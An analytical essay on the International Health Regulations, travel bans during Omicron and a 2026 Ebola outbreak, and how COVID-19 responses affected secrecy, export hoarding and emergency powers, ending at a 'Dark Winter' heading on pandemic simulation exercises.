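The IHR offer a bargain to governments that fear the consequences of reporting an outbreak. Countries promise to tell WHO quickly about dangerous events and not to restrict travel and trade more than the danger requires. In response to the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in 2021 and Ebola in 2026, countries with outbreaks kept the promise to report better than countries that feared the disease kept the promise to limit restrictions.

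### What the 2005 regulations require

SARS, a lung disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not report it to WHO until February 2003, and the disease spread to more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. SARS was not on the old regulations' list of diseases, so China had broken no rule by staying silent, and WHO had no clear legal basis for the travel warnings it issued that spring. The legal researcher Reza Khabook explains in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the 2005 regulations were largely a response to this failure.

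The new rules, which took effect in 2007, apply to any event that could threaten health across borders, including a chemical leak or a disease that nobody has named yet. Officials who learn of such an event ask four questions:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

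If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox or SARS without going through the questions, and officials must always put Ebola through them. The fourth question looks odd, since it can oblige a country to report an event partly because others may overreact to it.

WHO can also act on unofficial reports, for example from doctors or newspapers. It then asks the government to verify them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government will not cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other countries what it knows. So the minister who wanted to keep the Tarn fever figures secret could not count on hiding the outbreak itself.

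Before declaring a PHEIC, the head of WHO must find that the event is extraordinary, risks spreading disease to other countries, and may need a coordinated international response. If the affected country agrees that the event qualifies, the head of WHO consults a committee of outside experts about what to recommend. If the country and the head of WHO still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether to declare a PHEIC. WHO's "temporary recommendations" expire after three months unless it renews them, and countries don't have to follow them.

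Under Article 43, countries that go further than WHO recommends must base their measures on scientific principles and the available evidence of a risk to health. The measures must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health well enough. A country that turns travellers away or delays them for more than a day must inform WHO within 48 hours, explain its health reasons, and review the measure within three months.

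These conditions are fairly demanding, but nobody can enforce them. If WHO finds a measure unjustified, it can only ask the country to reconsider. Khabook overstates what the regulations require by saying that the country must revise or remove the measure. An affected country can request talks, and arbitration takes place only if both sides accept it.

### A second alarm, and the American refusal

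WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The best-known change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely within several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also need rapid international action that involves whole governments, not just health ministries.

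Before the change, WHO could only declare an emergency or not, so a regional Ebola outbreak and a virus in every country received the same label. Wenham had wanted a scale of terms for much the same reason. Other amendments commit countries to equity and solidarity, ask WHO to help remove barriers to getting medical products where they are needed, and create a committee to help countries carry out the rules, but none of them lets WHO overrule a national travel ban.

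The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. Its health department said they would allow WHO to order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This was wrong, because WHO's recommendations remained advisory. The department also objected to the larger role that the amendments do give WHO in distributing medical products.

### South Africa reports Omicron

South African scientists found a heavily mutated form of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and their government reported it to WHO on 24 November. The next day, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November, WHO named the variant Omicron and the United States announced restrictions on travel from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing South Africa for being good at genetic sequencing.

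Article 43 gives the bans some support in the first few days, because it lets countries act on the information they have when evidence is insufficient. Nobody yet knew whether Omicron was deadlier or could evade vaccines. President Biden said the U.S. ban would give Americans time to get vaccinated. But Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, and other countries found it too. Once the variant was spreading in Europe, a ban that covered only southern Africa no longer matched the risk. Britain dropped its ban after about three weeks and the United States after about five.

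### Ebola in 2026 and the four questions

Busby (2026) reports in *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation* that the first known death in the 2026 epidemic came nearly a month before anyone confirmed the disease. Anderson (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the news site Health Policy Watch, gives several reasons for the delay. Ituri, the Congolese province where the outbreak began, was at war. The early symptoms resemble those of malaria or typhoid. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, and routine tests were designed for a more common species of the virus and missed this one, Bundibugyo. Citing press reports, Busby adds that early samples reached Kinshasa at the wrong temperature, and that the American aid agency USAID had overseen sample transport until the Trump administration closed it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, declined to blame funding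 cuts alone.

By 16 May there were eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri, as WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records. On those facts the answer to all four questions is yes:

- At least four health workers had died of what looked like a haemorrhagic fever, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment, so the impact was serious.
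- Clusters of deaths had appeared in several districts, and the virus is rare, so the event was unusual.
- Two travellers from Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, so the virus had already crossed a border.
- Travel restrictions were likely, given what had happened over Omicron.

Any two of these would have been enough. In principle the test could have worked weeks earlier, because it doesn't require a diagnosis, and a series of unexplained deaths among nurses is arguably both serious and unusual. But somebody has to notice that the deaths are unexplained, and health workers could easily mistake the early cases for malaria. The 24-hour limit could not make up for this, since the 24 hours begin only when officials have assessed the event.

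Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said WHO had been "a little late" to identify the outbreak. Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' work and does not replace it. He was right about the rules, which leave detection to the affected country's government, even if the country has few laboratories.

Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May, after consulting the Congolese and Ugandan health ministers. Three days later, he said that no head of WHO had ever done so before convening the Emergency Committee (WHO, 2026). The rules allow this order when the affected countries agree. The committee met on 19 May, supported his decision and agreed that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency. WHO rated the risk as high in the region and low globally.

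The epidemic has grown much larger since late August, when WHO had counted 5,794 cases. As of 2 December 2026, Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The only larger Ebola epidemic was the West African one of 2014–16, which infected about 28,000 people. Health workers were following up 79 to 84 per cent of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent. The PHEIC remains in force.

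### The bans, and the reasons for them

WHO's declaration included advice that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because such measures usually come from fear and "have no basis in science". It warned that they push people towards unmonitored crossings and hinder the response. A day later, on 18 May, the United States barred most foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. CDC (2026) gave these reasons in its order:

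- An infected person can travel for up to 21 days without symptoms, so airport screening may miss them.
- Travellers from the region pass through busy hubs such as Nairobi, Dubai and Istanbul, which makes their route hard to trace.
- With fewer foreign arrivals, officials could concentrate on monitoring returning Americans.
- The government needed thirty days to assess the danger and make a plan.

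The order exempted American citizens and permanent residents, but four days later CDC removed the exemption for permanent residents (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens*, 2026). In July the government also began barring citizens who had been in Congo from flights home until 21 days after they left the country. It used a separate "do not board" procedure because the CDC order never applied to citizens.

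On 26 May, Canada suspended visas and similar documents for residents of the three countries for 90 days and required other recent visitors to quarantine for 21 days. CP24's *More than 24,000 immigration documents could be suspended by Ebola border measures* (2026) put the number of documents affected at more than 24,000. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada introduces temporary border measures* (2026) called the risk to Canadians low and justified the measures as a precaution, mentioning the severity of the disease and the coming football World Cup. In July, Canada also barred foreigners who had recently been in Congo.

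African governments imposed restrictions too. Rwanda refused entry to foreigners who had been in Congo in the previous 30 days (Tourism Update, *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*), and Uganda closed its border with Congo (Kabumba and Banchereau, *Ebola outbreak can be stopped, WHO chief says*). By 28 May fifteen countries had some kind of restriction. The head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, blamed Western countries and called it unacceptable that South Sudan faced restrictions without a single case (Cullinan, 2026, *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*). He had a strong point about South Sudan, but Western prejudice does not explain the restrictions imposed by Rwanda and Uganda.

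### Do the bans meet Article 43?

The American and Canadian bans go further than WHO's advice, so they have to satisfy Article 43. In its temporary recommendations of 22 May, published in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry, and it asked countries to report any travel measure they took.

Travel bans have some scientific support. In 2014 a man from Liberia fell ill in Dallas and infected two nurses before he died. By mid-July 2026 Europe had seen a few imported cases, including one in France and two patients flown to Germany for treatment. So WHO's phrase "no basis in science" is too sweeping if it means that a ban can never keep an infected traveller out. But CDC also stated in its order that people do not spread the virus until they have symptoms, so monitoring travellers after arrival is a workable precaution.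 CDC rated the immediate risk to the American public as low.

The bans are harder to defend on whether less restrictive alternatives were available. In May the United States sent its own citizens through a few airports for screening and let them go home. If that was adequate for an American nurse returning from Bunia, it is hard to see why it was inadequate for a Congolese colleague on the same flight. CDC answered that monitoring capacity is finite. This could be a good argument, but the order contains no estimate of how many travellers there were or how many the system could handle. The government later stopped citizens from flying home too, which removed much of the inequality by making the measure more restrictive.

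The Canadian ban of July has a similar weakness. The explanatory note in the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Minimizing the Risk of Exposure to Ebola Disease* (2026) reports that officials had screened 1,486 travellers by 16 July and found none with symptoms or a probable exposure. The note nevertheless concludes that there were "no other reasonable alternatives to achieving a coordinated regional response". Article 43 concerns alternatives for protecting health, but if the aim is to coordinate with a neighbour that has a ban, the only option is another ban. Canada was already using an alternative, since it still admitted foreigners from Uganda and South Sudan under quarantine.

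Canada's other reasons for its restrictions were better. Officials estimated that Congo was reporting only 28 per cent of cases, and travellers who could not fly to the United States under its new rules had begun flying to Canada and crossing the border by land. The American restrictions had created a problem for Canada, which then added its own. Other countries' entry rules also affected the airline KLM, which cancelled some flights to Uganda because the rules now applied to its crews. WHO's advice was meant to keep such flights running.

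Canada promised to notify WHO, as Article 43 requires. The American order does not mention the regulations or the PHEIC. CDC had called thirty days the minimum it needed to assess the risk, but it kept renewing the order, most recently on 10 November. The renewals in June, July and August changed nothing, so they seem a poor substitute for a review.

### The quarantine site in Kenya

In May the United States also planned to use a military base in Kenya to quarantine Americans exposed to Ebola, instead of flying them home. Americans would build and staff the site, and Kenyan health authorities would have no part in it. A rights group objected that the United States was willing to impose a risk on Kenyans that it would not accept for its own people. Gostin (2026), an American professor of global health law, recounts that a Kenyan High Court judge blocked the plan on 28 May and that the court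 extended the block on 2 June. Protests followed, and two protesters were shot dead. By 17 July, however, seven American aid workers were in quarantine at a US facility in Kenya.

Khabook points out that Article 43 fits this case badly because it concerns what countries do at or within their own borders. The IHR could not delay the site, but the Kenyan court did so under Kenyan law. American courts might also eventually block the exclusion of permanent residents, which Gostin thinks is probably unconstitutional, but he expects any Supreme Court ruling to come too late to help them.

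### Is the United States still bound?

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 after a year's notice. But in May WHO's members, meeting as the World Health Assembly, declined to acknowledge the withdrawal letter and described the United States as a member that will lose its vote if it does not pay its dues by 2027.

Gostin argues that the United States remains a party to the IHR and is bound by everything in them except the 2024 amendments. If so, it must still comply with Article 43 and report its own dangerous outbreaks, since both duties date from 2005. This is probably the better reading, because the United States has rejected the amendments without renouncing the regulations. There is some doubt, though, because the regulations bind WHO's members through the organisation's constitution. They have rules for how a non-member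 can join or leave, but none for a member that quits WHO while still a party.

Whether the regulations legally bind a country may matter less than it seems. Canada is clearly bound but faces no penalty for an unjustified ban, and a country that isn't bound can still choose to cooperate. American officials stopped sharing information with WHO when the United States announced its withdrawal, and Busby urged the administration to let them start again.

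### Too little restraint, or a licence for emergency powers?

Gostin and Khabook think the regulations do too little to restrain governments. Gostin says travel bans violate them, while Khabook says only that blanket bans risk doing so. Events since May largely support the view that the restraint is too weak. WHO advised against bans before the first one, when the committee reported, and again on 31 May, when Tedros asked governments to reconsider. The United States and Canada then tightened their measures.

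Still, only fifteen of the 196 parties to the regulations had restrictions at the end of May. The European Union's Health Security Committee thought even entry screening unnecessary. Thailand, India and Singapore chose screening, monitoring or quarantine over bans. Most health ministries might have behaved this way without any treaty, but the American case does not show that governments generally ignore WHO.

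A different criticism is that the PHEIC itself encourages emergency measures. The Völkerrechtsblog article cites research on COVID-19 that found governments routinely invoked the declaration in their decrees and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful. On this view, the head of WHO acts much like the speaker in a securitization, and national governments use the declaration to justify powers they might not otherwise get.

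There is much truth in this for countries with an outbreak. In May 2026, WHO recommended that Congo and Uganda use emergency powers. It asked them to declare a health emergency, run the response under the authority of the head of state or another relevant authority, and stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad. It also attached conditions, including respecting human rights, providing food and money to people under movement restrictions, and working with local leaders to build trust. Securitization theory requires measures that go outside the normal rules. These measures did not necessarily do so, because they were to follow each country's own laws.

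The criticism does much less to explain foreign travel bans. When countries banned travellers over Omicron, the COVID-19 PHEIC had been in force for almost two years, so South Africa's report of the variant prompted the bans. In 2026 the American ban came a day after the declaration, but an American in Congo had also just caught the virus, and CDC relied on a power that Congress granted in 1944, before WHO existed. The graded alarm also had little visible effect. WHO said at the start that the epidemic fell short of a pandemic emergency, and governments that wanted bans imposed them anyway.

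A country that reports an outbreak can therefore expect pressure to use emergency powers at home and little protection from restrictions abroad. Tedros has warned that bans "discourage the transparency that saves lives" (WHO). Congo and Uganda were open despite what had happened to South Africa, and Gostin notes that the affected countries quickly sequenced the virus and shared the result. That is encouraging, but a government that successfully hid an outbreak would not appear in the evidence. Uganda also could hardly have hidden patients in intensive care in its capital.

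Uganda then did nearly everything the regulations call for from a country with an outbreak. It traced and monitored more than 800 contacts and had no new cases after 16 July, and the outbreak, which killed two people, had been declared over by 1 September, according to ATTA (2026), a travel trade association. Congo's epidemic could still spread across the border again, which is a reason to keep monitoring travellers from Uganda. But in November the United States renewed its ban on foreigners who had been in Uganda.

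## Did treating COVID-19 as a health problem prevent secrecy, hoarding and emergency rule?

COVID-19 is a much larger test of whether a health approach restrains politics than the Ebola bans of 2026, because it put nearly every government under pressure at once, while the bans affected travellers from a few countries. Health officials were prominent from the start. WHO declared a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, medical advisers stood beside ministers at press conferences, and many lockdowns rested on public health law. But security language was also common, so there was no purely medical response to study. Countries still differed enough in their language and institutions to allow some comparison, and researchers can often find out which officials withheld information, blocked exports or restricted movement, and what reasons they gave.

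### Secrecy

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police reprimanded him on 3 January for spreading false statements. The same day, China's health ministry, the National Health Commission, restricted what laboratories could do with samples of the new virus. Chinese journalists later reported that it had also forbidden laboratories to publish results without permission. A commission official eventually confirmed that it had told unauthorised laboratories to destroy samples, and justified this on health grounds, saying the aim was to prevent accidents.

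A Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen had sequenced the virus's genome by 5 January. Edward Holmes, a colleague in Australia, put the sequence online on 11 January with Zhang's agreement, and laboratories around the world used it to start designing tests and vaccines within days. The Chinese authorities released official sequences soon afterwards, but they closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the first release. The release that let laboratories start this work therefore seems to have happened without official approval.

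Wuhan's health commission reported no new cases for several days in mid-January, while the provincial legislature was holding its annual meeting. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. China has been even less open about the virus's origin. In June 2025, WHO's advisory group reported that China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. The group thought most of the available evidence pointed to spillover from animals, but could not rule out a laboratory accident without the missing information.

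War language probably did not cause the early secrecy, because it came later. Xi Jinping vowed to win a "people's war" against the virus on 10 February, three weeks after officials admitted that it was contagious (Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi, 2021, *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?*). Officials who fear blame for bad news have a reason to hide it whatever they call the problem, and China also concealed SARS in the first months of that outbreak. Security thinking may still have contributed, since the police who reprimanded Li were guarding public order, which the Chinese government regards as a matter of its own survival.

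Governments elsewhere also restricted information. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) at the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, followed 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. In 98 of them, the government placed major limits on media freedom in at least one quarter. Limits here include harassment of journalists as well as restrictions on what they could report or find out.

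Security procedures caused some secrecy in the United States. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the White House had made health officials hold high-level meetings about the virus in a room for classified discussions, which kept out experts without a security clearance. The European Commission was secretive for commercial reasons. It blacked out many passages in the contracts with vaccine manufacturers that it published, and in 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that it had not given the public enough access to them. A government that buys medicines from private companies will face demands for confidentiality even if no security agency is involved.

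Scientists, meanwhile, shared more data than in any earlier epidemic. By the end of 2023 they had posted more than 15 million sequences of the virus on GISAID, a database founded in 2008 after disputes like Indonesia's over bird flu data. This is good evidence that public health habits encourage openness among researchers, but they had much less effect on politicians and the officials who answered to them.

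### Hoarding

By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic, according to the World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). Most restrictions covered masks, medicines and equipment such as ventilators, but some extended to food and toilet paper. Members are supposed to notify the organization of such measures, but only 13 had done so, or 39 counting EU member states separately.

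International trade law generally forbids export bans, but it makes exceptions for critical shortages of essential products, health protection and national security. Most of the governments that reported a restriction cited the shortage exception, the health exception or both, so they could justify keeping masks from their neighbours entirely in terms of health.

The WTO warned that such bans can also harm the countries that impose them. A ban on mask exports lowers the domestic price, which gives local factories less reason to make more masks and smugglers more reason to take them abroad. Other countries may respond with bans on things the first country needs. A government whose hospitals are short of masks may still prefer to keep the masks it has today rather than wait for the larger supply it might have in two months.

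Most of the export restrictions did not last. Of the 117 that governments had imposed by October 2021, 45 were still in place, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports*. A year later, 27 remained (Freight News' *Export restrictions outpace import restrictions in latest WTO report*), and by May 2023 there were 21 (the WTO's *Report on G20 Trade Measures*, 2023). Of the 399 pandemic measures on trade in goods that governments had introduced by October 2021, 262 made trade easier, for example by cutting customs duties.

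Vaccines caused a longer dispute. By mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, high-income countries with about 14 per cent of the world's population had reserved about half of the doses that manufacturers had promised in advance. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its people more than four times over. There was a decent argument for ordering early and from several companies, because nobody knew which vaccines would work and the money paid for trials and factories that later supplied other countries too. The argument for keeping the surplus after several vaccines had succeeded is much weaker.

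COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 and delivered roughly 900 million. It had little money when rich countries were signing their first contracts, so it placed its orders late. It also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India. The Indian government largely stopped the institute's exports in March 2021, as a severe wave of infections began, and supplies to COVAX resumed only in November. India had opposed health security language at WHO, but it kept vaccines for its own people when they were dying in large numbers, as most governments probably would have.

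Rich countries had done much the same in earlier influenza scares. Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu, an antiviral drug that governments stockpiled against bird flu. A 2014 review of the trials found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. When swine flu appeared in 2009, a few rich countries had contracts that gave them first claim on most of the vaccine. Some later donated doses, and WHO eventually sent 78 million to 77 countries, but by then the worst of the pandemic was over.

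The American responses in 2009 and 2020 allow a rough comparison between civilian and military management. *Rethinking Health Security After COVID-19* (Moodie, Gerami and D'Alessandra, 2021) notes that CDC had the central role in distributing the swine flu vaccine. In 2020, military personnel far outnumbered civilian scientists in Operation Warp Speed, the $10 billion programme to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The paper argues that relying on armed forces in this way is unsustainable, which may be right. But Americans had priority for vaccines in both years, so putting a health agency in charge of distribution does not seem to have made the United States share them any sooner.

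### Emergency rule

Lawyers can test emergency health measures against the Siracusa Principles, which experts drafted in 1984 to interpret the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights. A government may limit rights such as freedom of movement to protect public health, but the limits must have a basis in law, respond to a real need, go no further than necessary and not discriminate. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may "derogate" from the treaty, which means formally suspending some of its obligations for as long as the danger requires. It must notify the other parties to the treaty, and it can never suspend certain rights, including freedom from torture and freedom of religion.

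A strict lockdown can pass this test. Alan Greene, a legal scholar, told the New Statesman (2021) that governments had strong human rights reasons for emergency powers in a pandemic, because they must protect life and prevent hospital conditions from becoming so bad that patients suffer degrading treatment. Greene also worried that an unpopular government could use the precedent against social unrest.

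Kolvani and colleagues used a similar standard. They counted breaches such as discrimination, abusive enforcement, measures without a time limit and restrictions on parliament, so a country could impose a strict lockdown and still score well. At their worst point in the fifteen months, 13 governments had no violations, 30 had minor ones, 57 had moderate ones and 44 had major ones. Thirty-five of the countries with moderate or major violations were democracies.

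Some of the abuses were severe. In Nigeria, law enforcement officers killed 18 people in the first two weeks of lockdown, by which time the virus had killed 12, according to *COVID-19 lockdown controls and human rights abuses*. Sri Lanka forced Muslim families to cremate their dead, claiming that buried bodies could contaminate groundwater, although WHO's guidelines allowed burial. The government gave a health reason for this health rule, but the rule violated a right that governments may not suspend even in an emergency. Bulgaria quarantined several Roma neighbourhoods and dropped disinfectant on them from aircraft.

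Courts and parliaments restrained some governments. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had shut down parliament illegally, and Malawi's courts stopped a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention, and the judges involved were purged in 2021. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

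Only ten of the Council of Europe's 47 members formally derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights. Britain, France, Italy and Spain all had strict lockdowns but relied on the limits that the convention allows in ordinary times. Greene argues that a state that confines its whole population should admit that the situation is exceptional, because otherwise courts may stretch the ordinary rules to fit the emergency and leave them weaker afterwards. His argument counts against seeing the low number of derogations as a success for the health approach, even though these four states claimed to be acting within the normal rules. It also applies to health framings generally, because a government can classify a severe measure as routine public health without making it any less severe.

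### How many of the powers lapsed?

The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. These figures stop in June 2021, when many emergencies were still in force. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of V-Dem's 2021 report, 31 per cent of countries had used emergency measures without a time limit. But most lockdowns and curfews had ended by 2023. Britain's Parliament, for example, let most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expire after two years.

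Some powers lasted because they had become useful for purposes other than public health. In March 2020 the CDC issued an order that let American border officials expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims, under the same 1944 law that it used against Ebola in 2026. Officials carried out more than 2.5 million expulsions before the policy ended in May 2023, long after most other American restrictions had ended. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government ruled by decree during the pandemic and in May 2022 declared a new state of danger, citing the war in Ukraine. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou, officials turned people's COVID-19 health codes red in June 2022 to stop them protesting about frozen bank deposits.

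The Hungarian case matches one of Hansen's patterns, in which a new threat replaces an old one. Officials in the American and Chinese cases did not need a new threat because the health measure itself served their purpose.

### Did security language make emergency measures possible?

*The Politics of Exceptionalism* (Kirk and McDonald, 2021) tests how far emergency measures depend on security language. It starts with the lockdowns and border closures in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, then examines the main speeches in which leaders justified them in the second half of March 2020.

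Boris Johnson called the virus "the biggest threat this country has faced for decades", and his health secretary spoke of a war against an invisible killer. Scott Morrison, the Australian prime minister, also compared the crisis to the Second World War but spoke more about risks to vulnerable people. Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand spoke of managing risk and being kind, and did not use the word "threat" in the speeches in which she set out and confirmed the lockdown. Yet New Zealand closed its borders to nonresidents and locked down when it had 102 cases and no deaths, whereas Britain kept its borders open and did not lock down until more than 300 people had died.

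Ardern was asking for more at an earlier stage, so she should have needed security language most if leaders needed it to win support for such measures. A poll during the lockdown found that 87 per cent of New Zealanders approved of the government's handling of the virus. Johnson had less persuading to do, because two hundred scientists had called for tougher measures and only 44 per cent of Britons thought the government was handling the outbreak well. Kirk and McDonald therefore suspect that his language followed public pressure instead of creating support.

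The New Zealand case gives reason to doubt that the language of risk keeps governments within the normal rules. Ardern said that no government in New Zealand's history had used a power like the border closure. In August 2020 the country's High Court ruled that the order to stay at home had been justified but unlawful for the first nine days of the lockdown, because the government had announced it before giving it a proper legal basis. What Corry calls riskification therefore led to a measure that was briefly outside the law. The case doesn't support war language either, since the measure worked well and the court heard and decided the challenge openly.

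The comparison has limits. New Zealanders had watched the disaster in Italy on television, and they knew that WHO had declared an emergency and that other leaders were talking of war. They may have already accepted from these sources that the threat was existential, so that Ardern didn't need to say it. The study also covers only two weeks in three wealthy island states with similar political systems.

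Evidence from other countries suggests that leaders' words were only loosely connected to the measures they took. *Words matter*, a study of leaders' pandemic speeches, lists Taiwan's and Norway's leaders among ten who called the pandemic a war or a battle. But Taiwan used its armed forces very little, according to Gibson-Fall (2021), in *Military responses to COVID-19, emerging trends in global civil-military engagements*. *The Publicness of Pandemic Security and the Shortcomings of Governmentality* observes that Johnson, Trump, Orbán and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro were all reluctant at first to treat the pandemic as a security matter, but Orbán was ruling by decree within weeks.

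Even the leaders best known for war talk may have used less of it than people remember. Baele and Rousseau (2022), in *At war or saving lives?*, compared Trump's and Johnson's speeches with a list of 222 words about security. Both men used surprisingly few of them apart from some well-publicised peaks, and Johnson argued for action mostly on the grounds that it would save lives. *Words matter* counted 136 war references by Trump across 23 speeches, an average of about six per speech.

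The argument that language had an effect rests on studies such as *War Metaphors in Political Communication on Covid-19*, which finds that leaders used war metaphors to prepare the public for hard times and to justify lockdowns and states of emergency. This shows what the leaders were trying to do, but not whether the metaphors worked. In an experiment in Italy in June 2020, Panzeri and colleagues described problems caused by the pandemic to some people with war metaphors and to others without, then asked which solutions they preferred. The metaphors had no general effect, though they did seem to make more warlike options attractive to right-wing participants and to people who got their news from independent sources. However, all the participants had been hearing war metaphors for months, so one more paragraph of them may have made little difference.

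### Health agencies, armies and constitutions

Sweden's Public Health Agency led the national response, and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became better known abroad than most ministers. The country relied mainly on advice and personal responsibility. Larsson (2021), in *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance*, attributes this approach to Sweden's constitution rather than to health leadership. The constitution allows a state of exception only in connection with war, protects agencies from direct control by ministers, and leaves hospitals and elderly care to regions and municipalities. The government did not try to seize emergency powers and could not easily have done so.

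Swedish leaders did not play down the danger. In March 2020, Prime Minister Stefan Löfven told the nation that life, health and jobs were threatened. Larsson describes the address as the first of its kind by a prime minister since the Second World War. The government also classified the virus as a threat to public health, which allowed the authorities to quarantine people by force, but they had not used this power by September 2021. Sweden had more deaths per capita than the other Nordic countries, though not necessarily more than elsewhere in Europe. Critics can fairly argue that the restraint led to more deaths.

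Domestic institutions mattered outside Sweden too. The state of a country's courts and parliament before 2020 is a better guide to how its government behaved than its leader's talk of war. *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* found that countries where a few parties held most of the power were more inclined to impose lockdowns. International IDEA's *Taking Stock of Global Democratic Trends Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found measures that were disproportionate, illegal, unnecessary or without an end date in 90 per cent of non-democracies and 43 per cent of democracies. More than two-thirds of the democracies with such measures had already been weak or declining. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, cites similar evidence that a strong rule of law reduced the risk of such measures.

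Disregarding democratic rules does not appear to have saved lives. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* finds that more democratic countries had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. This correlation does not prove that democracy reduced deaths, but it gives little support to governments that claimed they needed to act without democratic limits.

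A country's approach to public health may have had some effect on how it used its army. Gibson-Fall sorts national responses in the first six months of the pandemic into three groups. South Korea, New Zealand and Sweden used soldiers only for minor technical tasks. Most countries combined civilian and military work, and in a few, including Indonesia and the Philippines, the armed forces led the response. Gibson-Fall explains the differences by the army's past role in politics, the capacity of the health system, and the country's approach to public health. These factors tend to occur together. A country with strong clinics has less need of soldiers and is also more likely to have a confident health ministry, so one cannot tell from this pattern how much the approach contributed on its own.

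### What joint purchasing changed

The EU's experience with masks and vaccines separates the effect of framing from the effect of institutions better than most comparisons. In early March 2020, Germany and France restricted exports of masks even to other EU countries, including Italy, which urgently needed them. The European Commission persuaded them to relax these controls and introduced export licences for the EU as a whole. From that summer, it also negotiated vaccine contracts for all 27 members, which could buy doses roughly in proportion to their populations, so small countries such as Malta and Cyprus did not have to bid against Germany.

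Governments were as frightened in June as in March and spoke of the virus in much the same way, but by June they had a shared buyer and a rule for dividing the supply. Within the EU, these arrangements prevented much of the hoarding that a shortage would otherwise have caused.

Toward other countries, the EU behaved more like a single large state. By November 2021 it had contracts for up to 4.6 billion doses, about ten for each inhabitant. It also introduced export controls on vaccines in January 2021, which Italy used to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU had still exported more than a billion doses by October 2021, while the United States and Britain had kept nearly all of their early production at home. Joint purchasing enlarged the group the buyers were trying to protect, but people outside it still had to wait for doses.

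### Where the causes cannot be separated

Scarcity probably explains most of the export bans. Governments with very different politics imposed them within weeks of one another, justified them by shortages, and lifted most of them as production caught up with demand. But fear of the virus and talk of war faded over the same period, so the bans would have declined in much the same way if either had been the main cause. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find a country where leaders kept talking of war after masks became plentiful, or one where masks ran out and nobody was afraid.

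The slower effects of securitization are even harder to isolate, and comparing speeches from one month cannot measure them. Holst and van de Pas argue that the pandemic strengthened a concern with security that already dominated global health. A prime minister who avoided the word "threat" in 2020 still relied on plans, laws and supply contracts that earlier governments had made, some of them after decades of warnings about health security.

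The legal basis for the lockdowns shows the difficulty. In England, the health secretary ordered people to stay at home under a public health act of 1984 rather than the general law on civil emergencies. Parliament had added the relevant powers to that act in 2008, after SARS and the revision of the IHR, when health security was at its most influential, though they look like ordinary health law. New Zealand used its Health Act of 1956, which predates talk of global health security by decades.

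## What political effects have pandemic simulation exercises had?

Governments rehearsed for a pandemic many times before COVID-19, often in tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers responding to a scripted crisis. These exercises cost little because nobody moves real patients or supplies. *PIPDeploy*, an article on a vaccine-planning game, summarises a WHO manual that also lists drills, functional exercises and field exercises, which take more preparation and come closer to real operations.

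Some tabletop exercises train the people who would have to respond. The best-known ones also aimed to persuade politicians that a danger deserved more money and attention. In securitization theory's terms, they presented a threat to an audience.

### Dark Winter

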